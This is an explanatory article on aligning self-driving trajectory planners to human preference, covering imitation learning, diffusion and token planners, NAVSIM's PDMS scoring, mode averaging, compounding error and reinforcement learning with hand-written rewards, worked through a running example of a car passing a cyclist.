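# Aligning self-driving trajectory planners to human preference with reinforcement learning

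## Trajectory planners and how they are trained

A trajectory planner is the part of a self-driving system that outputs the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. A controller turns that plan into steering, throttle and braking, and a moment later the planner produces a new one. Engineers mostly train planners to match what human drivers did in recordings. A planner trained this way drives roughly like those drivers, but it has no setting to make the car bolder or more careful. Several research groups have tried to add one with reinforcement learning, in which the planner produces trajectories, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the ones that score well. Aligning a planner to human preference means making those scores reflect what people want from the car.

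Planners differ in their inputs, but many now use the format from *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of recorded driving scenes. The planner receives images from up to eight cameras, a cloud of points from laser scanners (LiDAR), the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation command (left, straight or right). It returns future positions called waypoints. Usually, as in *BrainWAM* (2026), it returns eight waypoints, one every half second for four seconds. At a steady 36 km/h they lie 5 metres apart, and the last one is 40 metres ahead.

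A car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a two-lane road. The driver can follow the cyclist or use the oncoming lane to pass. Following and passing are two modes, meaning distinct manoeuvres that are both possible in the same scene. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) use this situation in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to explain what they mean by aggressive driving, with passing as the more aggressive choice. Suppose that 70% of the logged drivers in this situation followed and 30% passed (these percentages are invented).

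Unlike a planner that outputs one trajectory per scene, a generative planner can represent a 70–30 split. It learns a probability distribution $p_\theta(x \mid o)$, the probability of trajectory $x$ given the observations $o$, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. Engineers can then draw any number of candidate trajectories from it.

### Two kinds of generative planner

Diffusion planners turn random noise into a trajectory in steps. During training, the software takes a logged trajectory $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$, and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

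$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ runs from nearly 1 (an almost clean trajectory) down to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network receives $x_t$, the noise level and the scene, and predicts $\epsilon$. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction. To plan, the software starts from pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. Li and colleagues' planner does this ten times. Because the starting noise is random, one run may end with the car behind the cyclist and another with the car alongside. For their NAVSIM results, Li and colleagues drew 100 candidate trajectories per scene and filtered out the unsuitable ones.

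A planner in a moving car has little time for denoising, so *PRIX* (2025) and *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025) start from template trajectories with added noise. *PRIX* clusters the logged trajectories and uses each cluster's centre as a template, so one template might be a left turn and another might keep the lane. With these templates as a starting point, two denoising steps are enough.

Token planners write a trajectory piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. The model for this approach is Waymo's MotionLM, which Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, built to forecast the motion of several road users together. Its vocabulary has 169 tokens. Each token stands for a small change of position, with 13 options forward or back and 13 options left or right. The model adds one token per road user every half second, and each choice depends on all the earlier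 ones:

$$p_\theta(a_1,\dots,a_T \mid o) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}, o)$$

Here $a_t$ is the set of tokens at step $t$. When the car is behind the cyclist, its possible trajectories split into following and passing as soon as a leftward token has substantial probability. Once the sampler has drawn a couple of leftward tokens, the probabilities of later tokens shift toward completing the pass.

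A token planner also gives the exact probability of any token sequence, which is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion planner gives probabilities for its individual denoising steps, from which it is harder to calculate the probability of a finished trajectory. This difference matters for methods such as GRPO and DPO, which tune a planner by making some trajectories more probable and others less.

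### Imitation, reinforcement and human feedback

Imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, trains the planner to reproduce logged human trajectories. In its standard form it looks for the weights that make the logged trajectories as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,x)\sim D}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid o)\big]$$

$D$ is the set of logs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. MotionLM maximises this quantity directly, while diffusion planners use the noise-guessing loss as a workable substitute. The formula depends only on how often drivers passed the cyclist, not on whether passing was a good idea.

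During imitation training, each step continues from what the human driver did, but on the road it continues from the planner's own previous output. A small error therefore leads to a position slightly unlike those in the logs, where the next error is likely to be larger. Seff and colleagues acknowledge this long-known weakness in their own model.

Reinforcement learning trains the planner to make a number, the reward $R$, as large as possible:

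$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{o\sim D,\;x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid o)}\big[R(x,o)\big]$$

The trajectory $x$ now comes from the planner instead of the log, so the planner can learn from manoeuvres that few or no recorded drivers made, provided it sometimes samples them. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing the cyclist and 0 for following. A planner that matches the logs then earns 0.3 on average, and the best possible planner earns 1 by passing every time, even into oncoming traffic, because this reward doesn't penalise collisions. For this reason, researchers usually start from a planner that already imitates well, and many add an anchor term, a part of the loss that keeps the tuned planner close to the original.

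The reward can be a formula that engineers write by hand, or it can come from people's judgements. The modern form of the second approach goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game and asked which was better. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give the preferred clip the higher total score, and ordinary reinforcement learning then maximised that score. People needed to judge less than 1% of what the system did. One task involved driving style. In the Atari racing game Enduro, the program learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with the other cars, although the game awards points for overtaking. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, also learned a reward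 from pairwise comparisons, in a simulated driving task. They used comparisons because some behaviour, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, is hard to demonstrate.

The method then became famous through language models and returned to driving in work on simulated traffic. Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, had people pick the most realistic of five computer-generated versions of each of 500 scenes. After the model was tuned on those choices, the share of simulated vehicles that crashed or left the road fell from 27% to 5% in the main test. Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-Drive*, tuned a diffusion planner on pairwise comparisons judged by simple rules and a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) instead of people. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, did something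 similar with a token planner of the MotionLM type. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) outlines a likely standard sequence: general pretraining, then imitation, then tuning on safety and preference feedback, then tests in simulation. Another survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), explains that many scenes have several feasible trajectories, and the preference stage addresses which of them is more appropriate.

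### How researchers score a plan

The oldest measures are distances. If $p_t$ is the planned position at waypoint $t$ and $p_t^*$ is the position in a reference trajectory, usually the logged one, then the average and final displacement errors are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - p_t^*\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert p_T - p_T^*\rVert$$

A generative planner produces many candidates, so its ADE depends on which of them are measured. The minimum ADE is that of the candidate closest to the log, while the mean ADE is the average over all candidates. The gap can be large. Before any preference tuning, Li and colleagues' planner had a minimum ADE of 0.37 and a mean ADE of 1.04 on ordinary driving.

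The cyclist shows where such a gap comes from. Say that two trajectories of the same manoeuvre lie 0.5 metres apart on average, and that a following and a passing trajectory lie 5 metres apart. One planner matches the logs, so that seven of its ten samples follow and three pass. Another planner always follows. Here are their errors, averaged over the logged drivers:

| Planner | Minimum ADE | Mean ADE |
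|---|---|---|
| 7 samples follow, 3 pass | 0.50 m | 2.39 m |
| All 10 samples follow | 1.85 m | 1.85 m |

The second planner no longer produces a manoeuvre that 30% of drivers chose, and this lowers its mean ADE. A lower mean ADE can therefore result from better driving or just from less variety. Li and colleagues also criticise both ADE and FDE. A plan that passes the cyclist slightly faster than the logged driver did has a larger error, even though the manoeuvre is the same. They used human evaluators to judge style. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS) also relies on human judgement, comparing a plan with trajectories that raters have scored.

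All these distances come from open-loop tests, in which the planner plans once from recorded input and its plan does not affect what it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the car moves, the planner gets a new view from the new position, and mistakes can build up. NAVSIM is open-loop in this sense, although it includes a short simulation. A simulated controller drives the car along the fixed four-second plan while all other road users repeat their recorded motion, so the cyclist will not swerve and an oncoming car will not brake. Li and colleagues nevertheless label their NAVSIM results "closed-loop metrics". According to *S2Planner* (2026), the benchmark's score does not measure long-horizon driving among road users who react.

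That score is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS. Dauner and colleagues define it for each scene as

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | 0 after hitting a road user, 0.5 after hitting a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC, drivable area compliance | 0 if the car leaves the road surface, otherwise 1 |
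| EP, ego progress | distance along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner estimates to be safely possible |
| TTC, time to collision | 0 if the car, continuing straight at its current speed, would hit something too soon, otherwise 1 |
| C, comfort | whether acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within fixed limits |

PDMS gives passing the cyclist a higher score than following, as long as there is room to pass. Suppose the rule-based planner would pass, and following makes 40% as much progress. Following then scores (2 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.75, and a clean pass scores 1. A pass that runs too close to an oncoming car loses the time-to-collision points and scores 0.58.

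Papers usually report PDMS out of 100, averaged over all scenes. *S2Planner* warns against rebuilding that average from the averages of the five terms. For TransFuser, a common baseline planner, the averaged terms give 80.1, but the real score is 84.0. When a planner does badly in a scene, it tends to fail on several terms at once, and multiplying the averages counts those failures more than once. Human drivers score 94.8 and lose almost all of the remaining points on progress. In tests by Zhu, Qu and colleagues (*When the Score Becomes the Target*, 2026), a planner called DrivoR also scored 94.8, but this is weak evidence that it drives as well as a person.

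Dauner and colleagues ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners in 15-second closed-loop simulations, with each planner replanning ten times a second. For every type of planner, PDMS tracked the closed-loop results better than a score based on displacement errors did. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and closed-loop score, though over only eight planners. The planner ranked third on PDMS came fifth in the closed-loop test. Displacement error was a very poor guide to which planner drove better. A useful error measure would have a correlation near −1, but the paper reports −0.36 over seven planners, and the values in its own table give about −0.14.

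PDMS gives no weight to driving direction, which matters directly in the cyclist case. Zhu and colleagues built 42 matched pairs of trajectories, one in the correct lane and one shifted sideways into a lane for oncoming traffic. The shifted trajectories travelled 8.8 metres against the traffic on average, but the mean score changed by only about 0.00002. Passing in the oncoming lane therefore doesn't lower the score in itself. The extended score in the second version of NAVSIM, EPDMS, adds a penalty for driving in the wrong direction. But Wang and colleagues describe the scorer as waiving a penalty if the recorded human driver broke the same rule. The same pass can therefore lose points if the recorded driver stayed behind the cyclist, but not if that driver went past.

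## What "average behaviour" means and when imitation produces it

A common complaint about imitation learning is that it produces an average driver. That can mean a path between those that different drivers took, the manoeuvre that most of them chose, or a blend of cautious and bold driving with no way to select either style. These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

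### The mean path

Take the cyclist again, and reduce each trajectory to one number: how far the car is to the left of its lane's centre after three seconds. The 70% of drivers who follow are at 0 metres, and the 30% who pass are at 3 metres. A planner that outputs a single number $y$ and trains on squared error has the expected loss

$$L(y) = 0.7\,y^2 + 0.3\,(y-3)^2$$

The derivative, $2y - 1.8$, is zero at $y = 0.9$. The loss there is 1.89, against 2.7 for always following and 6.3 for always passing. Training therefore pushes the planner toward an offset of 0.9 metres, which no driver chose. That is too far out for following and too close to the cyclist for passing. More data doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the 70–30 split more precise. Switching to absolute error does help, because the best answer is then the median, 0 metres.

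*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes the same failure with a racing driver who sometimes steers left of an obstacle and sometimes right. The learner represents the steering as a Gaussian with fixed variance, and it drives into the obstacle. For such a Gaussian, maximising the probability of the logs is the same as minimising squared error. The learner fails because it can place only one peak, whereas a generative planner can put one peak at 0 metres and another at 3.

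*ReCogDrive* (2025) nevertheless describes a diffusion planner that learned an average of the several different trajectories experts took at an intersection. It adds that plans learned by imitation stay close to the expert's in distance but still frequently collide or leave the drivable area.

But a diffusion planner learns to minimise the squared error in its noise prediction, which blends the paths only early in the denoising. Starting from pure noise, the best estimate of the clean offset is 0.9 metres. When little noise remains (say $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$), a noisy offset of 2.8 metres almost certainly came from a pass, so the best estimate is close to 3. A well-trained planner that takes enough steps therefore ends near 0 or near 3. A planner that jumped from pure noise to a finished trajectory in a single step would output 0.9, and a badly trained one could also land in between. So *ReCogDrive*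 may be right about its own planner, but imitation with diffusion doesn't have to average paths.

### The commonest manoeuvre

A perfect generative planner samples a pass 30% of the time. But the car can carry out only one plan, and if the software always picks the most likely manoeuvre, the car never passes, even though the planner has learned to.

Real selection rules are a little more elaborate. In the closed-loop tests of Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a Waymo report, the software draws $R = 128$ trajectories and picks

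$$y^* = \arg\min_{y_i}\; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j}\text{ADE}(y_i,y_j) - \alpha\Big(\text{Progress}(y_i) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_j \text{Progress}(y_j)\Big)$$

The first term favours the candidate that is closest, on average, to all the others. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, favours candidates that get further along the route. With the distances from the earlier example (0.5 metres within a manoeuvre, 5 metres between following and passing), the first term is 1.85 for a following candidate and 3.65 for a passing one, so the car follows when $\alpha = 0$. If passing gains 10 metres of progress, the car passes in every such scene when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.18.

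That is a large change in driving style without any retraining. Baniodeh and colleagues use $\alpha$ in a similar way, adjusting it until planners of different sizes are about equally assertive. They judge assertiveness by how often each planner makes significantly more or less progress than the human driver did. The control is coarse, though, because the same $\alpha$ also applies at junctions and in merging traffic.

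Selection can only choose among the trajectories that were sampled. If a manoeuvre has probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. Li and colleagues use 8 samples per scene when they tune their planner with reinforcement learning, and 100 when they run it on NAVSIM. A manoeuvre with 2% probability would appear in 15% of groups of 8 and 87% of groups of 100, so reinforcement learning would have no chance to reward it in 85% of the tuning groups. A pass with 30% probability would appear in 94% of groups of 8.

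Baniodeh and colleagues increased the number of sampled trajectories from 8 to 1,024, clustering each set into six representatives. With more samples, the six covered the different kinds of manoeuvre better, and the closest one came nearer to what the driver did. The gains shrank as the number of samples grew, and beyond some point sampling from a larger model used compute more efficiently.

### The blend of styles

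Li and colleagues describe the log as a weighted mixture of driving styles:

$$P_{\text{data}}(x) = \sum_{i} w_i\,P^{\,i}_{\text{pref}}(x)$$

Here $P^{\,i}_{\text{pref}}$ is the distribution of trajectories that drivers of style $i$ produce, and $w_i$ is that style's share of the data. Suppose a quarter of the drivers are assertive and pass the cyclist 90% of the time, while the rest are cautious and pass 10% of the time. The overall share of passes is $0.25\times0.9 + 0.75\times0.1 = 0.30$, the same as in a log where every driver passes 30% of the time.

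A planner that matches this log perfectly passes in three scenes out of ten, more or less at random. An assertive passenger would want it to pass in about nine, and a cautious one in about one. The planner has no modelling error to fix, and more data of the same kind would not help, because the planner lacks information about who was driving. The driver's habits would supply this quickly, since a single pass raises the probability that the driver is assertive from 25% to 75%. But planners usually receive only a few seconds of history (five, in Baniodeh and colleagues' models), which seldom include an earlier decision of this kind.

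### Does imitation capture only the average?

Li and colleagues use the mixture to argue that planners need human feedback. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Logged driving combines many styles, and some kinds of behaviour are much more frequent than others.
2. Imitation training brings the planner's distribution closer to that of the log.
3. Behaviour cloning therefore captures average driving, and a generative planner mostly produces the frequent manoeuvres.
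4. Such a planner rarely produces the best behaviour unless the software samples exhaustively.
5. In some scenes, people want a manoeuvre that is infrequent in the log.
6. So training has to include human feedback, which shifts probability toward what people want.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Baniodeh and colleagues also report that "less interesting modes, like driving straight" dominate their data. The difficulty is in the third, which Li and colleagues support by saying that planners often suffer from mode collapse, overfitting to the mean behaviour and ignoring the full range of preferences. The measure they give for the second premise points the other way. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the log to the planner, often called the forward KL:

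$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{data}}}\big[\log P_{\text{data}}(x) - \log P_\theta(x)\big]$$

The divergence is zero if the planner passes the cyclist 30% of the time, 0.78 if it passes 1% of the time, and infinite if it never passes. The training objective therefore penalises a dropped manoeuvre more heavily than almost anything else. The reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions, penalises it far less, with a value of only 0.36 for a planner that always follows the cyclist.

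Ke and colleagues recommend the reverse KL. When the planner is too inflexible to match the log, the forward KL makes it spread probability over the space between the manoeuvres, and it hits the obstacle, whereas the reverse KL makes it settle on one side. If the planner can match the log exactly, the choice doesn't matter, because every divergence then has the same optimum, as *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out.

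Collapse therefore needs a further cause, such as an inflexible network, too little data or imperfect training. Without one, the argument still supports the weaker claim that a planner that copies the log perfectly produces a manoeuvre found in 2% of the log 2% of the time. This is a real limitation, but the argument doesn't show that fixing it requires human feedback, because a better selection rule or a style label might also work.

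Li and colleagues' measurements suggest that their planner could still produce bolder manoeuvres before any tuning. In test scenes where the human drove aggressively, the untuned planner's closest candidate had an ADE of 0.77 from the human's trajectory, compared with 1.49 for the average candidate. The samples therefore already included something fairly close to the human's trajectory, although ADE can't show whether it completed the overtake. In one of the three scenes the paper illustrates before and after tuning, the original planner was already changing lanes to get round a vulnerable road user, but too slowly.

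*DIVER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a different argument that imitation leads to collapse. Each recorded scene occurs once and comes with one trajectory. The data distribution for that scene therefore puts all its probability on that trajectory, and so does the planner that makes the log most probable. On this view, even a diffusion planner, however flexible, must collapse onto the logged path.

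The derivation is correct for a planner that memorises every scene separately, but real planners use the same weights for all scenes. If a log contains 1,000 similar encounters with cyclists and the car passes in 300 of them, a network that can't distinguish those 300 does best by giving every encounter a 30% chance of a pass. A network that memorised every encounter would pass in the same 300, which isn't average driving either. The argument is stronger when the dataset is small for the size of the network, or when the input reveals what the driver did, for instance because the car was already drifting left. It doesn't predict what the planner will do in scenes that weren't in its training data.

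If imitation tended to collapse, one might expect more data to make it worse. Li and colleagues pretrained their planner on three amounts of data and tested it on ordinary driving:

| Training samples | Minimum ADE | Mean ADE | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 810,000 | 0.4007 | 1.0901 | 0.2801 |
| 3 million | 0.3859 | 1.0776 | 0.2577 |
| 6 million | 0.3672 | 1.0415 | 0.2612 |

Diversity, which measures how much the candidates differ from one another, fell by 7% overall, and Li and colleagues conclude that the planner learned a more concentrated distribution. But the table has no error bars, and the entire fall came between the first two dataset sizes, followed by a slight rise. The minimum ADE fell by 8% at the same time. It should have risen if the larger datasets had removed manoeuvres that people use, as it did in the cyclist example, where losing the passing manoeuvre raised it from 0.50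 to 1.85 metres. The more likely explanation is that the planner stopped producing some trajectories that nobody would drive. However, the test set was ordinary driving, so a loss confined to rare scenes could have gone unnoticed.

### The case for more and better imitation

Waymo's scaling study is the strongest evidence for staying with imitation. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 token planners, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving. Human safety drivers did all of that driving, so the team had already been selective about whom to imitate. As the team used more computation for training, the prediction loss, the minimum ADE and an average error that weights each candidate by its probability all fell. In the examples they show, larger models produced more accurate and more varied candidates.

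The improvement carried over to closed-loop tests. Baniodeh and colleagues gave each planner a route and ran 30-second simulations in which it replanned ten times a second and some of the other road users reacted to it. The number of failed scenarios fell steadily as training computation grew. Earlier studies had often found that better open-loop scores don't lead to better closed-loop driving. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared planners of quite different designs, whereas their own planners differed only in scale.

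A scenario counted as failed if the planner caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver. If the safety driver stayed behind the cyclist and the planner made a clean pass, the extra progress could count as a failure. The study therefore shows that larger imitators drive more like Waymo's safety drivers, but not that passengers would prefer the result.

As scale increased, the prediction loss seemed to level off toward a value above zero. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this value could be the entropy of the data, the part of human behaviour that the inputs can't predict, but they think the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the planner's basic scene description are more likely causes. In the cyclist example, entropy alone sets the minimum loss. The 70–30 split has an entropy of 0.61 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms),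 and no amount of unlabelled data lets a planner predict better than that. Labelling each trajectory by whether the driver was assertive or cautious would lower the minimum to 0.33 nats.

Adding a style label $s$ changes $p_\theta(x \mid o)$ to $p_\theta(x \mid o, s)$. The training objective stays the same. The planner should pass the cyclist 90% of the time when the label is "assertive" and 10% of the time when it is "cautious". A simpler option is to filter the data and imitate only trajectories of the desired kind.

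Xu and colleagues provide evidence for both. Their pretrained planner's Rater Feedback Score rose from 7.29 to 7.84 out of 10 after they trained it on 2,037 examples to imitate only the trajectory that human raters had scored highest in each scene. When the planner also received a suitable manoeuvre as an input, such as "left lane change", the score reached 8.06 and the ADE fell from 3.08 to 2.72 metres. A vision-language model chose the manoeuvre, so this version needs that model to run while the car is driving. Because the label named a manoeuvre rather than a style, the result is indirect evidence for style labels. Filtering by style also has some support. Training Li and colleagues' planner to imitate aggressive clips made it more aggressive, though less so than reinforcement learning did.

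Better selection alone helped Xu and colleagues much less. When they had the vision-language model choose among 12 candidates from the original planner, the score rose only from 7.23 to 7.30. This is evidence against the idea that a planner's candidates always include good plans that a better selection rule would find. The evidence isn't decisive, because a better judge might have picked better candidates. The score also stops rising once a plan falls within a tolerance region around a rated trajectory, and the ADE of the chosen plans did fall by 8%.

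### Compounding error

If every logged driver had passed the cyclist at the same speed and with the same gap, there would be no differences to average, but a planner trained by imitation could still fail.

One reason is that small errors build up on the road. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. A learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encountered can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, because in the worst case one mistake causes a mistake at every later step. For a learner that makes ten decisions a second for ten seconds, with an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10 mistakes. If the errors didn't affect one another, it would make 0.1 on average.

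Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive and asks the expert what to do in each situation it reaches. It adds these answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to $T$, as long as the expert can recover quickly from a mistake. For cars this usually requires a simulator, because letting a half-trained planner drift off course on a real road is unsafe.

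Researchers still dispute how bad the problem has to be. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic growth can be avoided. When behaviour cloning maximises log-probability, as MotionLM does, the amount of data it needs can be independent of the length of the task. Their conditions include a bounded total reward and a learner that can represent the expert.

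Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such guarantees require the imitator to match the expert more closely than is possible when actions are continuous, as steering and acceleration are. They prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances naturally die out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites this as definitive evidence that a better learning procedure isn't enough.

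The planners in this field have some protection against compounding errors. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, a diffusion model did better than plain squared-error imitation, and better still when it carried out four or eight actions between observations. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that motion tokens also reduce compounding, because they are too coarse to pass on tiny errors. Although its plans are long, Waymo's simulation carries out only the first tenth of a second of each one. Following each plan for longer might limit the drift, but the car would then react later if the cyclist swerved.

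*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) uses HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real scenes, to test a version of DrivoR that outputs a single trajectory. The planner scored 18.6 with behaviour cloning and 33.2 with a form of DAgger in which the learner controls every car in the scene. In one example, the car starts near the edge of the road. The cloned planner steers too little and drifts off, while the DAgger-trained one slows down and returns to its lane.

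The gap nearly closed for the standard DrivoR, which proposes 64 trajectories and picks the one with the highest predicted PDMS. It scored 35.7 with behaviour cloning and 38.5 with the new method. On the hardest scenes the cloned planner led by 32.5 to 21.6, apparently because it drove fast enough to escape cars that were trying to hit it. Its average speed when it did crash was 5.3 metres per second, against 2.0 for the other planner, so "average" and "timid" both describe its driving poorly.

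Rowe and colleagues argue that more data alone won't remove these faults. In their simulator, behaviour cloning stopped improving after about 100 million steps. In Waymo's results, failures were still falling with scale. But Rowe and colleagues' 335,000 scenes of 20 seconds add up to less than 1,900 hours, so their plateau is weak evidence of what happens at Waymo's 447,000 hours.

### Causal confusion

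A planner can also choose the right action by relying on the wrong information. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, a recording with ten steps a second has 300 steps, and the right action at 299 of them is to stay stopped. A planner that receives the car's speed can be right 99.7% of the time with the rule "if stopped, stay stopped", without using the traffic light at all. If it were driving the car, it would never move off after stopping. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls this the inertia problem and reports that earlier researchers traced it to spurious correlations in the data.

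In the closely related copycat problem, the planner infers its previous action from the recent past and repeats it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this as the most frequent form of causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) cites a driving experiment in which planners with access to the car's past positions predicted the logged driving better than planners without it, but drove worse.

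Many current planners are vulnerable to this problem. The NAVSIM inputs include speed and acceleration, and Li and colleagues' planner also receives its past actions. A planner that copies its own low speed will stay behind the cyclist, and an engineer could easily mistake this fault for a cautious style. Training on logs from bolder drivers wouldn't necessarily fix it, because bold drivers are also usually doing what they were doing a tenth of a second earlier.

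Researchers disagree about whether this is a separate fault. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier work attributed it to the same drift into unfamiliar situations that makes errors compound. Fixes include training the planner to predict its speed as an extra task, or to discard information about its previous action. But each case has needed its own fix, and none has been shown to work on another. The general remedy is to query an expert during driving, as DAgger does, which is expensive.

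## Reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards

A hand-written reward is a formula that can score every trajectory a simulated car produces, which avoids the expense of having an expert answer questions while the planner drives. Engineers choose what the formula counts, such as collisions, progress and comfort, and how much weight each item gets, so the reward includes only what they thought of and managed to write down. Preference alignment can use the same learning algorithm, but its score comes from judgements about which trajectory is better.

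A hand-written reward can differ from human preference even on something as simple as progress. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares two ride services under a reward equal to the fraction of the route covered. One always drops its passengers off halfway, while the other completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both earn an average of 0.5 per trip, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second for their own commutes.

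### Adding a reward to imitation

At Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before with so much real driving data. Their planner chooses steering and acceleration $a$ in each situation $s$, and training maximises the sum of two terms:

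$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the reward the planner collects driving in simulation, with $\gamma$ slightly discounting later rewards. The second is ordinary imitation of the logs $D$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. In practice, Lu and colleagues made one imitation update for every eight reinforcement learning updates.

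The reward covers only safety:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\; 0) + \text{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\; -2,\; 0)$$

Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the gap to the nearest vehicle in metres, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is how far the car is beyond the road edge (negative while it is on the road). Passing a parked car at a distance of 0.6 metres brings a penalty of 0.4 at every time step. The penalty for leaving the road starts one metre inside the edge and reaches its maximum one metre outside. A car standing still in a clear spot receives zero, the highest possible reward, so the planner can learn to make progress only from the imitation term.

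To find hard scenarios, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which recordings would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them. These are the results for planners trained on the hardest 10% of the data, where a failure is a collision or leaving the road:

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, relative to the human |
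|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in simulation (MGAIL) | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenarios, the combined planner failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods. Across all scenarios, it did slightly worse than MGAIL, by about as much as results varied between training runs.

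This pattern follows from how the two terms work. In a common scene, the logs hold many good examples to imitate, and the reward is usually zero because the car isn't close to anything. In a rare scene, the logs hold few examples, and a small error can take the car into a situation they don't cover at all, but the reward there is still higher for better driving.

Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of each planner by type. Clipping an object or leaving the road accounted for 24 of MGAIL's failures and 10 of the combined planner's. Seven of the combined planner's failures came from moving into another lane at the wrong time or place, compared with none of MGAIL's. The reward penalises small gaps and road edges but has no term for lanes. In another 15 failures (six for MGAIL), a vehicle hit the planner's car. Those vehicles were replaying their recorded motion and couldn't brake, so some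 of these crashes might not have happened in real traffic.

### Learning without human trajectories

Lu and colleagues needed imitation because reinforcement learning alone produced a car that swerved, accelerated abruptly and made little progress. Four years later, *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, dropped imitation of human drivers. Its system has two planners. The first, the teacher, receives the exact positions of other road users, a map and the state of the traffic lights, and learns by reinforcement learning in simulation. The second receives camera images and learns to copy the teacher.

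The teacher starts from random weights and learns with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It drives for up to 22 seconds in a simulated scene while a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, lowers the probability of the others, and limits how much each update can change the teacher. Training took 21 hours with 196,608 scenes running at once. It covered about 2.9 million hours of simulated driving, more than six times the 447,000 hours in Waymo's scaling study.

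At each of the 110 steps, the teacher receives

$$r_t = h_t + g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}$$

The first term, $h_t$, is −1 for a collision and about −2 for leaving the road, depending on speed. Either event ends the drive. The second, $g_t$, is a single bonus of 0.5 for reaching a goal. The six scores $q_{t,k}$ lie between 0 and 1 and cover lane keeping, position within the lane, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because the reward multiplies them, a smooth ride can't make up for speeding.

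The teacher never copies a human path, but human driving still shapes its training because each scene starts from a recording and the goals come from positions that the human driver later reached. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) removes this influence with a simulator that places vehicles and goals randomly on a map and uses no logged trajectories.

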